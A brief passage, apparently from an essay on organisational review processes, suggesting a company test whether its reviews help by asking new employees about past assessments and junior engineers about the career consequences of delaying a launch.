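A company can check whether its reviews provide these benefits. It could ask new employees whether old assessments helped them understand a product, and ask junior engineers when one of them last delayed a launch and what happened to that person's career afterwards.
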